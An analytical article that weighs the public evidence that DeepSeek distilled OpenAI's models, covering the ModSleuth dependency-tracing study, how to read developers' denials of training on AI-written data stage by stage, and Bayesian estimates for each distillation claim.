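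When the Global Times covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. The expert quoted against Anthropic, Tian Feng, had led a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

### What developers' own documents leave out

A developer's technical report or model card can confirm that another model contributed to training, but these documents are often incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system for tracing such contributions.

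1. An AI agent gathers a model's official documents, including papers, model and dataset cards, and code.
2. It records every model and dataset they mention, then works out which exact version each name refers to.
3. It links them by what they did, such as writing, filtering or grading data, and attaches the passage that supports each link.
4. It repeats the search for each contributing model and dataset.

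The researchers count a link as direct if it affected the model's training and indirect if it only influenced the developer's decisions, for example through an evaluation. They applied the system to four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. The system found 1,060 links that passed a check against the cited evidence, done with help from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The best general-purpose AI tool they tried found 314.

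Chains ran up to eight steps. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant model from Ai2, states that OpenAI's models generated its training data. Its appendix also mentions examples from another Ai2 system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. An investigator who noticed traces of Claude in DR Tulu might therefore suspect secret copying when the likelier cause is a dependency that the paper's main text left out. (A default setting isn't proof that Claude wrote these particular examples.)

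Other links appeared only in code. Olmo 3's paper describes one of its post-training datasets in general terms, while the file names in a training script point to answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Most of the operations ModSleuth found were supported by only one kind of document, so someone who reads only the papers will miss many of them. The developers themselves did not know about some of the links.

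The audit also shows that indirect routes to a popular teacher are common. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in it 43 times as a generator, filter or judge of data.

ModSleuth can find only what developers have declared somewhere, so its counts are minimums. A secretive developer will appear to depend on fewer models than an open one, and Adhikesaven and colleagues warn against comparing models by their counts.

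### Reading a denial by training stage

Readers often take a developer's statement about AI-written data to cover all of training when it covers only one stage. The wordings below are typical examples, not quotations.

| Statement | What it excludes, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We pre-trained on human-written text" | AI text chosen for pre-training | AI text that filters missed; mid-training and post-training |
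| "We used no synthetic data" | AI text the developer knowingly generated | Chatbot answers from annotators or vendors; a stage the statement doesn't cover |
| "Any AI text was not intentional" | A plan to copy | How much there was, and at which stage |
| "We did not query the teacher" | Direct collection | Public datasets, bought transcripts, other distilled models |
| "We did not train on the teacher's outputs" | The teacher's text by any known route | Text nobody recognised; in a narrow reading, grades from the teacher |

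SmolLM3 shows that it can be hard to say whether training data is "synthetic". Its pre-training data includes FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages chosen by a classifier that was trained on ratings from Llama 3 70B. A developer could truthfully say that people wrote such pages, even though a Llama model influenced which of them went into SmolLM3's training data.

The most useful statements specify the training stage and the source of the data. Microsoft, for example, made separate claims about MAI-Thinking-1's pre-training data and about distillation. DeepSeek admitted that V3-Base's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but this concerns pre-training and does not show where R1's fine-tuning examples came from. The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide summaries of their training data. How useful these summaries are depends on which stages they cover, whether they include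 purchased data, and whether the developer checked where its suppliers got it.

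## Weighing the evidence in the DeepSeek case

The dispute over DeepSeek and OpenAI involves a model that gave another company's name, account logs that outsiders can't see, and a denial that covers only part of training. People usually argue about it as one question, whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI. But DeepSeek has released several models, and OpenAI's text could have reached each of them in several ways. It helps to separate four claims:

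- The pre-training data of V3-Base, from which DeepSeek built both its V3 chatbot and R1, contained text written by OpenAI's models.
- DeepSeek collected answers directly from OpenAI's models and trained V3 or R1 on them.
- DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's o1.
- DeepSeek trained its later models on answers collected from OpenAI.

### What V3 called itself

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and users of X and Reddit soon posted answers that identified the model as ChatGPT. ITC.ua (2024) reported on 30 December that V3's answers also specified the 2023 version of GPT-4. V3's output included some of GPT-4's jokes, with the same punchlines, according to EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*.

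Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, said that V3 had obviously been exposed to raw ChatGPT answers at some point, but that it wasn't clear where and could have been an accident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, said developers can save money by distilling an existing model. According to the summary in All Global News' *DeepSeek AI Model*, Khlaaf added that even with so much AI text online, a model trained on ChatGPT's text won't necessarily reproduce OpenAI's customised messages.

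Khlaaf's point is a reasonable objection to the idea that stray web pages are the whole explanation. OLMo 2, for example, picked up such self-descriptions mainly in fine-tuning. But its fine-tuning data was public, and V3 could also have learned ChatGPT's name from a dataset someone else had compiled.

The version number doesn't help much either. One would expect a reference to GPT-4 from 2023 if the training text came from old web pages or an old public dataset, but a developer querying OpenAI in 2024 might have collected the same answer. The jokes are even weaker evidence, since a joke that GPT-4 tells often is probably on many web pages and may have been there before GPT-4 existed.

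V3's self-description is good evidence that its training data included text from OpenAI's models, but poor evidence that DeepSeek collected that text itself. It has almost no bearing on whether DeepSeek distilled o1, because V3 identified itself as an older model that didn't reason the way o1 does.

### The accusations of January 2025

After R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that Sacks gave no details of this evidence and that OpenAI declined to provide any. OpenAI did say that it worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and revoked the accounts involved.

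Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. This is the most specific allegation, and it directly concerns data collection. It is also the only item in the public record that clearly places the collection before R1's release. If it is accurate, web contamination doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's contact with OpenAI's text.

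However, the account gives neither an exact volume nor a month. "Large volumes" could mean a few hundred thousand exchanges, which a company might use for benchmarks alone, or many millions. The month matters because OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, so anything Microsoft saw before September can't have involved o1's public versions. Even a precise record of collection wouldn't show that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

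Later that year, a committee of the US House of Representatives reached a firmer conclusion, that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation of OpenAI's models to create R1 (quoted in Mahmood, 2026, testimony to the same committee). If the committee relied on what OpenAI had told it, its conclusion is another judgment of the same evidence.

### DeepSeek's answers to the referees

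DeepSeek answered some of this in September 2025, when *Nature* published its peer-reviewed R1 paper. In the supplement, DeepSeek writes that it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have gained knowledge from them indirectly. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores developers on how much they disclose, reproduces the passage in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

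DeepSeek added that it "did not intentionally include" synthetic data from OpenAI in the cooldown phase, the last stretch of pre-training, when developers lower the learning rate and often switch to more carefully chosen text. It said all the data in that phase came from ordinary web crawling.

The admission nearly settles the claim about V3-Base's pre-training data. DeepSeek had some reason not to make it, although it also gave the company an innocent explanation for V3's behaviour. A large crawl from 2024 with no ChatGPT text would be surprising anyway. DeepSeek didn't disclose how much of this text the data contained, or how it knew that OpenAI's models had written the answers. If it could recognise them, it could presumably have removed at least some.

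The most important gap in DeepSeek's denial is that both statements concern V3-Base, and neither covers the examples DeepSeek used to turn it into a chatbot. Those examples could easily be why V3 tends to call itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek also reused some of them to train R1 on tasks other than reasoning. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for its disclosure of how it acquired data, and noted that DeepSeek hadn't fully accounted for the data used between V3 and R1. DeepSeek's general policy also mentions licensed data from outside providers, who could have used a chatbot to produce it.

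DeepSeek was more direct about o1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. That is fair but limited praise. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so the referees could check whether its account made sense but could not verify it.

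### How contaminated web text could still have helped R1

One version of the accusation requires no secret querying. Subbarao Kambhampati, another of the paper's referees, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* why reinforcement learning depends heavily on the base model. The model makes, say, 15 attempts at each problem and gets a reward for the correct ones. If all 15 are wrong, it learns nothing from that problem.

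If the base model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

This is about 14% when p is 1% and about 79% when p is 10%, so a modest improvement in the base model can make many more problems usable for training.

V3-Base was already good at guessing answers, and *Science News* raises the possibility that this was partly because its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. If so, R1 benefited from OpenAI's work even if everything DeepSeek told the referees is true, though we don't know how much. DeepSeek's control experiment with an older Qwen model showed that o1's output wasn't necessary, but it didn't show the same for output from earlier chatbots.

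The dates make o1 an unlikely source of this indirect help. V3-0324, an update of V3, shows a drop in its knowledge of news beginning in July 2024, two months before the o1 preview was released. That test could have missed a small amount of later text, but most of the text from OpenAI models in V3-Base's crawl probably came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Could DeepSeek have copied o1's reasoning?

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so an ordinary customer could collect only its final answers and a summary of its reasoning. Nolan suggests that o1's step-by-step answers might still have been enough to help train a rival. They might have helped, but they can't have been a complete template for R1, because most of R1's output is the kind of exploratory reasoning that OpenAI hid.

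Someone could try to get around this by asking a model to explain how it reached an answer. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that American agencies accuse DeepSeek of doing so with American models. Such an explanation is useful training text, but it only reconstructs the hidden reasoning and may differ considerably from it.

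DeepSeek's own account of R1 shows where o1's text could have entered its training. Before the main reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on thousands of long worked solutions, which it calls cold-start data. Some came from prompting models, which may have included o1, for detailed answers with reflection and checking. Others came from R1-Zero, an earlier version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Human annotators then cleaned up the solutions.

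But R1-Zero solved most of the AIME problems without being trained on the cold-start data. DeepSeek added that data largely because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Copied solutions might have made R1's output easier to read and somewhat better, but they can't explain most of its mathematical ability unless DeepSeek misdescribed R1-Zero too.

Other laboratories' results make that less likely. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought attempts to replicate the work had shown that the recipe was good enough without them. The replications suggest that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's examples, but it could still have used them as a shortcut, particularly if it was in a hurry.

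### The record since 2026

In a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain the outputs of American models "for distillation in programmatic ways" and had used disguised third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, adds that the memo described the use of unauthorised resellers.

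This is far more specific than anything OpenAI had offered a year earlier. It gives a purpose and refers to DeepSeek employees, whereas Microsoft's observation concerned people allegedly affiliated with the company. But it mostly concerns a different period. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek was using these methods to train the next generation of R1.

It is also unclear how DeepSeek used the outputs. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who reported on the memo for Reuters, described distillation as having a stronger model judge a newer model's answers. Anthropic's logs show DeepSeek using Claude this way. Such judgments can train a student without passing on any of the teacher's wording.

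The White House made its own accusation against Chinese companies in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. In September, three American agencies alleged that a DeepSeek campaign running since late 2024 had contributed to the training of the earlier models V3 and R1.

That allegation covers the step from collection to training, which the earlier ones mostly left readers to infer. But most of the targets SecureWorld lists came out after R1. The list doesn't include o1, which is odd if the agencies had good evidence that DeepSeek had copied o1's reasoning. A campaign that began in late 2024 would also have had only weeks to influence V3.

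The Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The latest accusation concerns a much newer model. On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies the DeepSeek model as V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and attributes the claim to people with direct knowledge of the matter. OpenAI had released Astra about six weeks before that launch, in early September, which left enough time for fine-tuning but little for web contamination. However, the sources are anonymous, and both articles rest on the same reporting.

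All of this is weaker evidence about R1 than about DeepSeek's later models. A company that distilled OpenAI's models in 2026 is more likely to have done so in 2024, but it may have decided that distillation was worthwhile only in the intervening two years. DeepSeek may also have switched teacher models in that time, if Paech was right that R1-0528 had become more like Gemini.

### One body of text, several clues

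Combining the evidence requires first deciding how many separate pieces there are. Suppose a critic of V3 lists three findings: it calls itself ChatGPT, and its wording and refusals resemble ChatGPT's. These findings aren't independent, because a single block of ChatGPT's answers in the fine-tuning data could produce all three. The critic therefore can't simply give each finding a modest likelihood ratio and multiply them.

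A small model with invented numbers shows the size of the error. Let the block be present 90% of the time if DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI. Let it be present 50% of the time if DeepSeek didn't, because the company might have downloaded a public dataset or bought data from a vendor. Each finding then appears 80% of the time if the block is there and 20% of the time if it isn't. For one finding, the likelihood ratio for collection is

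(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.74 / 0.50 = 1.48

Multiplying three of these gives 1.48³, or about 3.24. The correct ratio for seeing all three together is

(0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 0.2³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³) = 0.4616 / 0.26 ≈ 1.78

Someone who started at 30% would end at 58% with the wrong calculation and 43% with the right one. More findings of the same kind would barely help, because even a hundred could prove only that the block was there, and the likelihood ratio for that is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8.

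Accusations can depend on each other in the same way. Sacks cited OpenAI's evidence, OpenAI was working with Microsoft, and the House committee may have relied on both. A reader who starts at a 10% probability of distillation and treats the three statements as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplies the ratios to get 125 and ends at 93%. If all three rest on one set of logs, the combined ratio is still about 5, which brings the reader to only 36%.

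### Combining the evidence

The likelihood ratios below are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones. The first table is for the claim that DeepSeek collected a large number of answers from OpenAI before releasing R1.

| Evidence | Ratio for collection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's 2024 observation and the claims of January 2025, counted once | 3 to 10 | Specific, but with no published volume; benchmarking or mistaken attribution could also explain it |
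| OpenAI's 2026 memo and the agencies' advisory, counted once | 1.3 to 3 | Mostly about later conduct; the advisory has errors in its dates |
| V3's name, jokes and general likeness to ChatGPT, counted once | 1 to 1.8 | A public dataset would produce the same traits |
| DeepSeek's statements in *Nature* | About 1 | They do not address collection |
| Product | 3.9 to 54 | |

The second table is for the claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers or on summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which makes the claim less likely. This was known before any of this evidence, so it belongs in the starting odds rather than in the table.

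| Evidence | Ratio for training on o1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of collection before R1's release | 1.5 to 3 | DeepSeek could have collected GPT-4's answers and never touched o1's |
| R1's high similarity to o1 in the likelihood test | 1 to 1.5 | The test used a poor reference model |
| Successful training of the same kind without o1's text | 0.4 to 0.8 | Expected if R1 didn't need o1, but quite possible if DeepSeek used it anyway |
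| DeepSeek's denial to the referees | 0.6 to 0.9 | A guilty company would probably deny it too, but would risk more by lying in peer review |
| Product | 0.36 to 3.24 | |

A product multiplies the starting odds. A starting probability of 30%, for example, is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by a product of 3.9 gives odds of 1.67, which is a probability of 1.67 / 2.67, or 63%.

| Starting probability | Collection before R1 | R1 trained on o1's answers or summaries |
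|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% to 86% | 4% to 26% |
| 30% | 63% to 96% | 13% to 58% |
| 50% | 80% to 98% | 26% to 76% |

The ends of these ranges are somewhat too extreme because they assume that every ratio is at its lowest or highest at once, so the middle is more useful. For collection, the geometric mean of the product's range is about 15, which raises a starting probability of 30% to 86%, and one of 10% to a little above 60%. People with quite different expectations should therefore conclude that collection is probable.

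For o1, the middle estimate is about 1.1, so the public evidence should leave a reader's view almost unchanged. This explains much of the argument over R1, because people who assumed that a Chinese laboratory must have copied o1 and people who assumed the opposite can both look at the whole record and keep their view. A low starting probability seems right because the claim requires DeepSeek to have collected answers, to have collected them from o1 in particular, and to have used them within a few months. Something between 10% and 30% is reasonable.

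The result for collection also depends heavily on one item, Microsoft's observation together with the claims of January 2025. Without it, the product falls to between 1.3 and 5.4, and a reader who starts at 30% ends between 36% and 70%. If Microsoft had misidentified the account holders, the case about V3 and R1 would be much weaker, but the case about later models would hardly change.

DeepSeek could have collected outputs without training on them. If there is a 70% chance that it used what it collected to train V3 or R1, which is another judgement, the 86% probability of collection becomes about a 60% probability of training.

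### A verdict for each claim

| Claim | Verdict | Record that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text was in V3-Base's pre-training data | Practically certain | A search of DeepSeek's crawl, which would also show how much there was |
| DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers before R1's release | Probable, about 85% | The prompts from the accounts Microsoft saw; benchmark questions would count against the claim |
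| DeepSeek trained V3 or R1 on answers it had collected | Slightly more likely than not, about 60% | V3's fine-tuning data, or a membership test on unpublished answers |
| DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's full hidden reasoning | Very unlikely, below 5% | Proof that someone had extracted that reasoning before January 2025 |
| DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's answers or summaries | Unproven, about 10 to 30% | The cold-start examples, with a record of which model wrote each |
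| DeepSeek trained later models on OpenAI's answers | Likely, about 85 to 90% | Training records for those models, or an independent review of OpenAI's logs |

The last verdict covers DeepSeek's later models as a group. It is based on OpenAI's memo and The Information's sources, with some support from Anthropic's separate logs, which show similar conduct towards another teacher model. Confidence should be lower for V4.1-Flash 1017 alone, because the claim that DeepSeek used Astra comes from one outlet's anonymous sources.

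Either company could do a lot to settle the questions about R1. The cold-start collection has only thousands of examples, so DeepSeek could show it to an independent reviewer without revealing its whole training set. OpenAI could give the same reviewer a random sample of the answers it sent to the suspected accounts in 2024. The reviewer could then use that sample to run the membership test for unpublished answers on R1's downloadable weights.
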